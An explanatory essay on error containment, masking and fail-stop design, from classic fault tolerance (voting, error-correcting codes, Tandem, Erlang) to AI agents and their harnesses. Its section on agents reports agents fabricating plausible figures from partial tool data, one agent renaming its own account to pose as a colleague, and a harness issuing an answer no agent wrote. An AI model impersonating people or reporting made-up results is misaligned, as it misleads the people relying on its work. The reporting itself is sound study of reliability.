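# Error containment and error masking in automated AI systems

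## Faults, errors and the ways a system can respond

Error containment and error masking are techniques from fault-tolerant computing, which builds reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. Containment limits how far the effects of an error spread. Masking delivers correct or acceptable output despite the error, so nothing looks wrong from outside. Both techniques are old and common. A network protocol masks the loss of a packet by resending it, and an operating system contains a crash by stopping the crashing program from overwriting another program's memory. However, a correction that keeps a service running can also hide that the system has used up some of its protection. Engineers disagree about how much of this hidden loss to accept, and more sharply now that the component making the errors is often an AI model.

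### Fault, error, failure

*Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which everyday English treats as near-synonyms. A *fault* is a defect or disturbance that can cause an error, whether or not it ever does. An *error* is a wrong value or state inside the system, which appears when the fault becomes active. A *failure* is a departure from the specified service at the system's boundary, where someone or something else depends on the result. For example, a programmer working on a billing program may type "less than" where "less than or equal" belongs (a fault). The mistake may have no effect for years, until two compared numbers are equal, the program takes the wrong branch (an error) and a customer gets a wrong bill (a failure).

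Whether a problem is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's example, a flat tyre is a failure of the tyre but a fault in the larger system that is supposed to get a driver to an appointment on time. Fitting the spare quickly masks the problem, while missing the appointment is a failure of the larger system. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe the same relation as a chain in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. An error spreads inside a component until it reaches the component's interface. The component then fails, and its failure becomes a fault in the next component. The chain can repeat through every layer of the system.

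### Detection, containment and masking

Saltzer and Kaashoek set out three basic steps for building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Detection means discovering that a value or signal is wrong, and it needs redundancy, which is extra information to check the value against. Containment comes from modularity, the division of a system into units that fail separately. Masking needs enough further redundancy to work out the right value, or one acceptably close to it.

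Masking therefore requires more redundancy than detection. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third reading usually shows which. For codes that protect stored or transmitted data, the difference can be calculated from the Hamming distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of bits that must change to turn one legitimate pattern into another. Such a code can detect up to *d* − 1 flipped bits but correct only (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down. A single flip can therefore be detected but not corrected at a distance of 2, and can be corrected at a distance of 3. Masking that exceeds its design limit can produce a wrong value with no sign of an error, as when two bits flip in a distance-3 code and the correction procedure produces the wrong legitimate pattern.

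Masking also depends on containment. A repair has to restore everything the error corrupted, using intact information, so the system must find the error before its effects cross a known boundary. Designers therefore usually put the check at the edge of a module.

### Four responses at a boundary

Saltzer and Kaashoek list four things that can happen at a component's interface when an error occurs inside it. The component can mask the error; it can detect and report it, which makes the design *fail-fast*; it can stop immediately, which makes it *fail-stop*; or it can do nothing and fail without warning.

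For example, a controller sets the speed of a cooling pump using three temperature sensors on the machine being cooled. It must run the pump at full speed when the machine is above 80 °C. The machine is at 84 °C, and sensors A and B read 84, but sensor C has drifted with age and reads 71. Sensor C has failed. Its failure is a fault for the controller, and the 71 in the controller's memory is an error. The failure to avoid is running the pump too slowly.

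A masking controller takes the middle of the three readings, 84, and orders full speed. The control room receives the same command that three working sensors would have produced. Taking the middle reading is a simple form of voting. A voter can also raise an alert about the reading that disagrees, but the output is correct with or without the alert.

A fail-fast controller reports that its readings disagree and that its command is doubtful. The plant's designers need to plan a response to that report, such as running at full speed as a precaution and calling a technician. Saltzer and Kaashoek add that a fail-fast component that correctly reports doubtful output has met its specification, so by definition it has not failed. It can still fail by not detecting its own error.

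A fail-stop controller responds to an error by stopping all commands. This prevents it from sending a bad command, but the plant has to detect that it has stopped. Plants typically use a timer for this, which cannot easily distinguish a stopped controller from a slow one. The pump also needs a default behavior for when commands stop. If the default is to stop pumping, a halt caused by one bad sensor will overheat the machine.

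For the last response, suppose the controller averages its inputs. The average of 84, 84 and 71 is 79.7, just under the threshold, so the pump stays slow. The command looks like any other and no alarm sounds, so the plant has to discover the problem as well as handle it.

Saltzer and Kaashoek present all four responses as ways in which a component may "contain" an error. The word fits the last response, doing nothing, badly, because the error is contained only in the sense that the damage has to leave through the component's interface. It fits masking well, because an error that the controller corrects internally does not spread. Masking is therefore a form of containment rather than an alternative to it. The responses differ in whether the error is visible to the next level up. The control room cannot at that moment distinguish a controller that takes the middle reading from one that averages,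 because both send an ordinary command and no alarm, even though only the first command is right. Reporting and halting both give the plant something to react to. A controller can also correct an error and log the correction, which matters because masking otherwise conceals the loss of redundancy.

Later in the same chapter, Saltzer and Kaashoek add two responses that fall between these. A *fail-safe* component replaces a wrong value with one known to be acceptable, even if it is not right, as when a traffic-light controller switches to blinking red in all directions. A *fail-soft* system, also called *fail-operational*, keeps working at reduced capacity, like a three-engine aircraft flying on two engines. A fail-safe design needs a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter after a fault and stay in without causing harm. The cooling pump's safe state is probably full speed and certainly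 not "off".

### Passing faults, lasting faults and error latency

A *transient* fault comes from a passing event. For example, an electrical spike makes sensor B read 140 for one sample, and reading the sensor again masks the error. A *persistent* fault keeps producing errors however often the controller retries; for example, sensor C will give 71 every time. An *intermittent* fault is a persistent one that is active only now and then, such as a loose connector that opens when the pump vibrates. The type of fault determines whether retrying, the least resource-intensive form of masking, can work.

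Retrying a failed call to a software tool may help an AI system less than one would hope. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified failure reports from 1,774 public code repositories for such tools. Of the failures whose persistence they could determine, 91.3% were permanent and 0.75% were transient. People are more likely to report faults that recur, as the paper acknowledges, so the true share of transient faults is surely higher.

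*Error latency* is the time from when a fault causes an error until the error is detected or makes the component fail. Long latency is harmful because it gives the error time to spread and a second error time to occur. Suppose sensor C drifts in March, and the controller masks the error by using the middle of three sensor readings. The drift is now a *latent* fault, present but unnoticed. In August a spike makes sensor B read 70 for a minute. The readings are then 84, 71 and 70, so the controller uses 71, and the pump slows down while the machine is hot. After the spike, the middle reading is 84 again, and a simple test of the controller finds nothing wrong. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe the same sequence in a memory chip, where one permanently stuck bit and one cosmic ray together defeat a code that can correct only single-bit errors.

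### What AI changes

The controller so far is ordinary code, and someone could in principle write down the right command for every combination of readings. Nobody can do that for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. If a neural network set the pump's speed from the sound of the machine, there would be no complete document to check its output against, and often no particular number inside the network that one could call wrong. Saltzer and Kaashoek remark that formal specifications are rare even for conventional modules. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, which makes some failures "subjective and disputable". Such cases become common with learned components.

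Many AI systems now in use are *agents*, which are AI models, usually large language models, that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, such as those for searching files, querying a database, running code or sending messages. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that runs those tool calls and passes back the results. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, it also calls the model in a loop and determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. It also describes a disputable failure, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the booking policy on a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, but its solution was better for the customer.

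The older vocabulary carries over to agents fairly directly. Iannillo and colleagues put the boundary at the exchange between agent and tool, so that a tool's failure is an external fault for the agent. The tool may answer late, incorrectly or not at all.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because a wrong output can be as well formed as a right one. A sensor with a broken wire tends to give an absurd reading, which a range check will catch, but a drifted sensor can give a wrong reading that looks plausible. Language models often make this second kind of error, and conventional integrity checks do little to catch it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) observes that these checks can confirm that a stored item is intact, but an intact item can still be wrong in meaning.

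Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how AI agents respond to explicit errors and plausible wrong values from their tools. The study ran 1,920 trials across six models. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. None of the six was a leading model by late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

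Such an error is hard to catch later. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give the example of an agent that received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 where the true total was $48,750; someone further along could have recovered from "the data is unavailable", but not from that. Writers on agents call this a *silent failure*: no alarm, and output that looks normal. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase for nearly the reverse, a component that delivers no output at all.)

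A harness can produce a silent failure on its own. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. Although the model had visibly stopped, the harness then issued an ordinary-looking final answer that no agent had written.

Error latency in agents can be long. Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs, using an AI model as the annotator. The original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover from an early fault. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, it renamed its own account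 "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The bad choice was the fault, the agent's false belief that it had asked Turner was the error, and the unfinished task was the failure. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account's original name, because the account was in a system outside the agent.

### Four views and five questions

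People who design and study these systems disagree about which response should come first when a system relies on AI. There are four main views:

- Systems should mask errors wherever they can, because people depend on the service continuing.
- A component should stop and report at its first error, because a wrong output that looks right does more damage than a missing one.
- Designers should treat the AI component as untrusted and limit from outside what its errors can reach, a position that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, put as a preference for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI".
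- Masking is acceptable only if the system reports each error that it masks, so that somebody can repair the lost protection.

Much of the disagreement turns on five questions:

- Do redundant components fail independently, or does one shared cause tend to defeat several at once?
- Can a check detect an AI system's errors as they happen, early enough to act on them?
- Do people notice the errors that automation has corrected or covered?
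- How far does one agent's error spread when several AI agents work together?
- Is there a safe state to stop in, or does stopping itself cause harm?

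## The case for masking errors so that service continues

Some services cannot safely pause. An aircraft that is about to land needs a steady stream of commands to its control surfaces, and a computer that halts to report one doubtful value may leave the pilots worse off than if it had used the value. Randell, Lee and Treleaven, in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, place aircraft and spacecraft computers at one extreme of reliability requirements, where users can tolerate only a momentary loss of service and nobody can make repairs during the flight.

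Many faults also end before anyone could respond to them. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) cites several studies in which permanent faults caused only a small fraction of detected errors. Stopping for a disturbance that has already passed interrupts service for little benefit. An operator cannot help much either, because a flight computer repeats its calculations many times in the second or so that a person needs to react to an alarm.

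The argument for masking errors is stronger for jobs with more steps. If each job has 1,000 steps and each step independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, a system that stops at every error would complete only 37% of jobs without stopping.

The case for masking errors is strongest for short, critical operations. Nelson, in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, recommends masking where a system must be extremely reliable for a short time and has no time for diagnosis. For systems that can accept a brief interruption, Nelson describes detecting the error, containing it in a replaceable module, and slowing or halting the system while it recovers.

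### Codes and retries

An error-correcting code masks damage to data that a system stores or sends. Saltzer and Kaashoek give a code that protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the checks. The sender chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

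- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Suppose noise flips the bit in position 5. The receiver counts again and finds that checks 1 and 4 fail while check 2 passes. Adding the labels of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the flipped bit, so the receiver flips it back. Three checks can distinguish eight cases, which is exactly enough for "no error" and an error in any one of seven positions. The proportion of check bits shrinks as the block grows, and seven are enough for 56 data bits.

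The receiver can correct errors without asking the sender to resend the data, which matters for a deep-space probe because replies take too long to wait for. When waiting is acceptable, a retry is simpler. The system repeats the operation with the same components, which works if the disturbance has passed. Retrying takes time and does not correct a lasting fault.

Codes of this kind protect data at rest or in transit. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, nobody has found a generally applicable code that survives arithmetic, so protecting a calculation means doing it more than once.

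### Three units and a voter

In *triple modular redundancy*, three copies of a unit do the same work on the same input. A voter compares the three outputs and passes on the one that at least two copies share. The system can therefore outvote a single bad copy immediately, without first diagnosing the fault. If all three outputs differ, the voter reports a failure. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed the technique in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* and checked their formulas by simulating component failures on an IBM 704. Hitt and Mulcare recount that Apollo's guidance and control system used the technique.

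The Space Shuttle used a larger version, with five identical general-purpose computers. During ascent, re-entry and landing, when the avionics had less than a second to recover from a failure, four of the computers received the same inputs, ran the same flight-critical calculations and sent the same commands. Software combined selected values into "compare words", which the four computers periodically exchanged and compared, as Nelson describes.

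Hitt and Mulcare write that fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, typically have to survive two failures. A fourth computer makes this possible. Three computers can outvote the first bad one, but if the remaining two disagree, there is no majority to settle which is right. Starting with four leaves three after the first failure, enough to outvote a second bad one. The first plan for redundant units was to discard any reading that strayed too far from the others and take the middle of the rest. NASA's history of the avionics records that managing redundancy looked fairly simple at first but turned out to be extremely complex.

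The gain from voting is easy to calculate if the units fail independently. Let R be the probability that one unit works for the whole mission. All three work with probability R³. Two work and one particular unit fails with probability R²(1 − R), and any of the three could be the one that fails. The triple survives in all of these cases, so its reliability is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.999 this comes to 0.999997. The chance of failure falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million.

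Voting among three units helps only if each unit works more than half the time. If R is the probability that a single unit works, the triple is more reliable than one unit when 3R² − 2R³ > R. Dividing by R and rearranging gives (2R − 1)(1 − R) > 0, which holds only when R is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the majority is more likely to be wrong than any one unit. At R = 0.4, for example, the triple works only 35% of the time.

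Without repair, a redundant system can fail sooner on average than a single component would, as Saltzer and Kaashoek illustrate with aircraft engines. Suppose an engine runs for 6,000 hours on average before it fails, engines fail independently, and an old engine is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. An aircraft has three engines and needs two. With three running, the first failure comes after 6,000/3 = 2,000 hours on average. With two running, the next comes after another 6,000/2 = 3,000 hours. The aircraft therefore lasts 5,000 hours on average, compared with 6,000 for a single engine.

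Both results are correct, because they describe different stretches of time:

| Hours of flight | One engine still running | At least two of three still running |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.999997 |
| 632 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 4,159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8,400 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The lines cross at about 4,159 hours, when a single engine's reliability has dropped to one half. Redundancy without repair makes the system more reliable before that point and less reliable after it. It therefore works very well for a six-hour flight but poorly for a machine that has to run for a year with nobody replacing failed parts.

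Masking transient faults is worthwhile however long the system runs, because the faulty unit recovers by itself. Saltzer and Kaashoek imagine an arithmetic circuit that performs a billion operations a second and makes one error every ten seconds, which would make it nearly useless. Three such circuits, with a vote after every operation, would fail about once in 500 years, because two circuits would have to err on the same operation.

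### Masking mistakes in the design

Three copies of one program contain the same bugs, just as three copies of one chip contain the same design errors. Hitt and Mulcare mention the design error found in the floating-point unit of a widely used microprocessor. Three of those chips would have produced the same wrong number, and a voter would have passed it on.

*N-version programming* tries to solve this by having separate teams write N programs from one specification. All the programs run on each input, and a voter picks the majority's output. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes, which researchers have tested. AI makes the extra versions far cheaper to write. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies the idea to programs that language models write, varying the model and the programming language to see whether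 the versions fail on different inputs.

A *recovery block*, which also dates from the 1970s, runs its versions one at a time. The system saves its current state, runs the first version, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the system continues. If it fails, the system restores the saved state and tries the next version. If every version fails, the block reports a failure. For a program that sorts a list, the test might check that the output is in order and has as many entries as the input.

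This takes less computation than running every version every time, but the delay after a failure is harder to predict, which is a drawback in flight control. It also depends heavily on the test. A sorting program that replaced one name with a copy of another would pass the test above. A coding agent works similarly when its harness runs the project's tests, undoes a change that fails them and has the agent try again. This works only if the harness can undo everything the agent did.

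### Voting on a model's answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Self-consistency* uses this variation by asking the question several times, extracting the final answer from each response and returning the most common one. In an early result reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), sampling 40 responses per question raised the score of Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

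The threshold of 0.5 does not carry over directly, because a question can have many wrong answers. With enough samples, the right answer wins if it is more common than each wrong answer. This happens when a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over ten wrong answers at 7% each. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, more samples only make the wrong result more certain.

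On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 difficult science questions, and majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. These percentages count the affected questions and are a poor guide to the overall score. A vote can turn a question that the model gets right one time in five into one that it always gets wrong, which lowers average accuracy only slightly.

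Voting has fewer errors to correct when the model is strong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times. The first answers scored 97.3% and the majority answers 99.0%. Voting corrected 18 wrong answers and overturned no right ones. Ku regards the gain as too small to matter, but voting removed nearly two-thirds of the errors, which is the more relevant measure for masking. A better reason for doubt is that GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% in four other single-answer runs on the same questions. The first of the five samples may have been a poor one, in which case voting gained very little. A small model in the same study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gained 98 questions from voting but lost 58 that its first answer had got right.

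*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that gains in modern models level off after a few samples and sometimes reverse. For agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting over the final answers of several runs added 0 to 2 percentage points. An early wrong action tends to commit a run to the wrong path, and different runs often make the same early mistake.

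This suggests voting earlier, before an error can affect later steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini produced one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes.

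If each sample is right with probability p and only one wrong answer is possible, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If p is 0.999, for example, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero without voting, about 35% with a required lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

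This is probably the best demonstration that the old arithmetic can work for language models. But the task was about as favourable as possible, since the prompt included the strategy and every step had one short, checkable answer. Most office work does not divide up like that. This matters because, in the same paper's model, the cost of reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

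### Ensembles

An *ensemble* asks different models the same question, instead of asking one model repeatedly, in the hope that they have different weaknesses. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a rule from distributed computing to set the number of agents. If the errors are not malicious, 2f + 1 agents can outvote f wrong ones, so three agents can tolerate one wrong answer and five can tolerate two.

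*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company could run on its own machines. Each model read images of a regulator's web page and listed the official hazard statements for a chemical. The test covered nine substances, ten times each. No model failed on substances with a single hazard statement. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69, Qwen in 30 of 70 and the vote in 1 of 70.

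The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by individual models, but the best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes on its own. A strong model gains little from two weaker partners, because they can outvote it. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently at their observed rates, both would have been wrong on about 4% of the runs, and GPT-5-mini would have lost the vote whenever they made the same mistake. With only nine substances, the results can't reliably show whether the ensemble performs differently from the best model alone. The ensemble still offers some protection to a designer who doesn't yet know which model is best at a new task.

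### Retries, backups and self-correction

Agents and their harnesses often retry a failed tool call automatically. Iannillo and colleagues' fault reports suggested that many tool failures do not go away with time, so retrying may not help. It can also do damage, because an error message does not prove that the action failed. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a retry pays twice.

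In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated faults of this kind in two office tasks, running each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. An agent that retried blindly duplicated actions in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and the fault rate. They added a wrapper that checked whether the action had taken effect and retried only if it had not. The wrapper also attached an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. With the wrapper, the agent duplicated actions in 0% to 20% of runs. At the highest fault rate, its success rate at activating a customer's account rose from 64% to 100%.

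In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well (80% success) as one that did both (72%), while one that retried blindly succeeded 58% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking what happened. The tests used one small Gemini model and unusually high fault rates, so I expect the size of the effect to differ in real systems.

A retry cannot help when the model's provider is down. Three of the 270 calls in Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment failed on all three attempts because Google's service was unavailable. The usual backup is for the harness to send the same request to another model or another company when a call times out or returns an error. The user may never notice. *Hedging* avoids the wait by sending the request to more than one model from the start. *HACO* (2026) hedges across a subset of the available agents and adjusts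 that subset to conditions. The designer can raise its reliability target, which requires more computation. In the paper's tests, HACO was nearly as reliable as running every agent at once.

Backups mask missing answers well. They do much less about wrong ones, since a plausible wrong answer gives the harness no reason to switch.

A model can also correct its own draft. In the simplest arrangement, the harness asks the model for an answer, then asks it to look for mistakes, and then asks for a revision. Current reasoning models do some of this unprompted in the working they produce before the answer, where they may notice a mistake and go back. Ku measured the effect of this working by turning it off. On the 1,037 law school questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with it and 95.5% without, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 95.4%. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only with the working,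 and 3 only without it. The working includes planning and ordinary deduction as well as correction, so these gains are an upper limit on what self-correction contributed. The model is also not an independent checker of its own work, because whatever misled it in the draft is still there when it reviews the draft.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that units fail independently, and the benefit can vanish if they don't. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that if two copies fail in the same way, the voter accepts the wrong result and flags the only working copy for repair. Hitt and Mulcare regard failures with a shared cause as the main threat to safety-critical avionics, ahead of physical breakdowns. Ku's results show that language models' errors can be far from independent. If GPT-5's errors had been independent between samples, a vote of five would have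 left well under one wrong answer across 1,037 questions. It left about ten, and on the questions that models missed, all five samples typically gave the same wrong answer.

The formula 3R² − 2R³ also assumes a perfect voter. Saltzer and Kaashoek's remedy is to replicate the voter too, and to delay the final vote as long as possible, as when two working engines overpower a dead one. Voters in AI systems are usually less reliable. They may be code that extracts answers from free text, or another model that judges whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In Tunctürk and colleagues' calculations, a voter that failed on 5% of requests would erase most of the triple's advantage over its middle model. The one failure they observed came from the voting rule. After a call to Gemini failed, the rule required the two remaining models to agree. One of them missed a hazard statement,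 so the system dropped the statement.

Finally, the designer has to know the error rate. The estimate that the arithmetic circuit will fail once in 500 years assumes that each copy makes one error every ten seconds. If errors come 20 times as often, the expected life falls by a factor of 400, to little more than a year. Meyerson and colleagues could measure their model's error rate before the long run because they knew the correct move at every step. Nobody has a list of correct answers for an agent that answers customers' letters or reviews contracts, and its error rate can change whenever the provider updates the model or customers start asking about something new. An operator who sees only the voter's output will not notice the change until the errors outnumber the correct answers.

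## The case for stopping and reporting at the first error

Some engineers want components to stop at the first error, mainly because a missing value is usually easier to handle than a wrong one. The next level of the system can detect that a value is missing, but a wrong value that looks right spreads into other calculations, stored records and decisions, each of which then needs its own repair. If a component always either gives a right answer or stops, the next level only has to replace the component when it stops.

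Engineers who favor stopping at the first error also want continuous service, but they make the surrounding system responsible for it. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) separates reliability, which means not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which means doing the right thing on time. In Gray's design, each module protects reliability by stopping when it detects an error, and the system restores availability by having a spare ready, so users experience the failure as a short delay.

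### What a clean stop involves

Halting is not enough by itself, because another machine has to take over the work. Schlichting and Schneider described such a machine in *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983). A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defined a fail-stop processor by three properties:

- The processor halts instead of making an error that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can find out that it has halted.
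- Part of its storage survives the halt, and other processors can read it.

Suppose such a processor halts halfway through a payroll run. Another processor detects the halt, finds payments for employees 1 to 400 in the surviving storage, and continues with number 401. It can trust the first 400 payments without rechecking them, because the failed processor halted before a wrong result could reach the storage.

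Stopping cleanly on failure also reduces the number of units a system needs. It takes 2f + 1 units to outvote f wrong ones. If failed units always halt, any unit still running is correct, so f + 1 units are enough.

### Spares, retries and transactions

Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines for jobs such as processing bank transactions. On a conventional machine of the time, a small fault could cause a 90-minute outage. In Gray's timeline, the operator took three minutes to decide to restart the machine and five more to save a record of the fault. The operating system, the database and the terminal network then had to start one after another. A Tandem system instead ran a program as a pair of processes, each with its own memory, on separate processors. When the primary process stopped, its backup took over almost at once.

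Fast repair changes the arithmetic of redundancy. The aircraft with three engines lasted less time on average than a single engine would, because nobody could replace an engine in flight. Consider instead two discs that hold the same data. Each fails after M hours on average, and replacing a failed one takes R hours. The first failure comes after M/2 hours on average. The other disc then fails before the replacement is ready with probability R/(M + R), and otherwise the pair is whole again and the cycle restarts. On average the pair lasts

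M²/(2R) + 3M/2 hours.

With Gray's figures of 10,000 hours between failures of a single disc and 24 hours to repair it, a mirrored pair fails on average once every 2.1 million hours, or 240 years. If nobody notices the first failure for 1,000 hours, the average drops to about 64,000 hours, or seven years. Using discs that last twice as long, but still fail unnoticed, would raise it to only about 225,000 hours, so prompt reporting improves reliability far more than better discs do. Tandem's records, covering over 100 million disc hours, showed an average of more than 5 million hours between failures of a pair.

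A spare process helps with a software bug only if the bug does not recur. Gray conjectured that most bugs remaining in well-tested programs depend on rare coincidences, such as two events arriving in an unlucky order, so a fresh process that repeats the operation will usually succeed. To check this, Gray read the error logs of the print-queue software on several dozen systems. When one process detected an error and stopped, its partner retried the operation, and only one of 132 software faults recurred. But this was one mature program, and restarting may help much less with the mostly permanent tool faults that Iannillo and colleagues found.

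The backup also needs a clean starting point. Gray's solution is the *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose a process moving $100 between two accounts stops after subtracting the money from one. The database uses its log of changes to undo the subtraction, and the backup then repeats the transfer from the original request, regardless of how far the first attempt got.

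Gray estimated from seven months of reports on more than 2,000 Tandem systems that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred and that fewer than one in a thousand had interrupted service. Hardware accounted for 18% of the 107 outages he analysed, compared with 25% for software and 42% for system administration. The data came from the manufacturer and covered perhaps half of all failures, but the hardware result would hold even with considerable undercounting.

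### Restarting as the normal way to recover

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes programs that can be stopped only by crashing them and started only by running their recovery procedure. Programs have to survive crashes anyway, so a separate shutdown procedure adds code, and it can be slower. In an informal test, a Linux machine took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 seconds to restart after a crash. The recovery procedure also runs at every start, not only in emergencies, so it is tested more often.

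The off switch is outside the component. An operating system can end a process without running any of that process's own code, so a malfunctioning component cannot block its own shutdown. Important data lives in separate stores that survive the crash. Recovery then works as follows:

1. A component sends a request to another component and sets a time limit for the answer.
2. If no answer arrives, it reports the silent component to a recovery manager, which crashes and restarts it.
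3. Waiting components receive an estimate of the recovery time and then repeat their requests.
4. Each request carries an expiry time and a note of whether repeating it is safe. If it is not safe, the system has to undo the operation, compensate for it or tolerate the inconsistency.

Restarting a component causes so little disruption in this design that the recovery manager can do it at the first sign of a possible fault. With faults present, a prototype completed 78% more requests than a version without these small restarts. This is some evidence that stopping individual components often can improve the service of the system as a whole.

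Candea and Fox restrict the proposal to internet services with short tasks, most of which the system can safely repeat. Many agents do not fit that description, because they may work for hours and take actions that a restart cannot undo, such as sending an email. Candea and Fox also acknowledge that the design does not handle wrong data by itself, since a component that promptly returns a wrong number never exceeds the time limit.

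*Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) describes Erlang, a programming language built on similar ideas, which Armstrong and colleagues developed at Ericsson for telephone systems. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and communicate only by messages. When a process meets an error it cannot handle, it ends, and the software that runs Erlang programs sends the reason to any process linked to it. If a whole computer fails, the linked processes receive the same kind of message, so one recovery procedure covers both cases.

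Erlang programmers separate workers, which do the job, from *supervisors*, which watch the workers and restart them when they fail. A supervisor restarts only the failed worker if the workers are independent, but stops and restarts all of them if they depend on each other. To prevent endless restarts, a supervisor that exceeds a restart limit fails too, which passes the problem to the supervisor above it. In Armstrong's example, the limit is five restarts in 1,000 seconds.

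Armstrong advises programmers to "let it crash", which mainly means that they should not guess how to handle cases the specification does not cover. Suppose a program translates instructions into numbers, and its specification gives 1 for "load" and 2 for "store" but does not include "jump". A cautious programmer might return a default number for "jump", which would put a wrong instruction into the output. Armstrong would write no code for that case, so that the process crashes when it receives "jump" and the error log records the input responsible.

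The main test of these ideas was Ericsson's AXD301, a network switch with over 1.1 million lines of Erlang. Armstrong found a trouble report in which a process had failed while the switch kept carrying traffic. Another report was specific enough for him to locate the fault in unfamiliar code. The evidence on overall reliability is much weaker. The reliability figure of 99.9999999% came from a presentation with no explanation of how it was calculated, and the switch's logs did not systematically record successful recoveries. The switch's chief software architect also found that restarting a failed process often worked, but when it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either, as one would expect if restarts clear temporary faults but not persistent ones.

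### When a component cannot detect its own error

All of these designs depend on something detecting the error, which is a weakness when a component does not detect its own errors. For example, a supervisor that only monitors for crashes will not detect a wrong answer.

Supporters of fail-stop design reply that the detector can be outside the component. In *pair-and-compare*, two units receive the same input, and a comparator passes on their output only if the two results match. Any mismatch disables the pair. Neither unit has to detect its own error, and the comparator does not have to identify the right answer or which unit is wrong.

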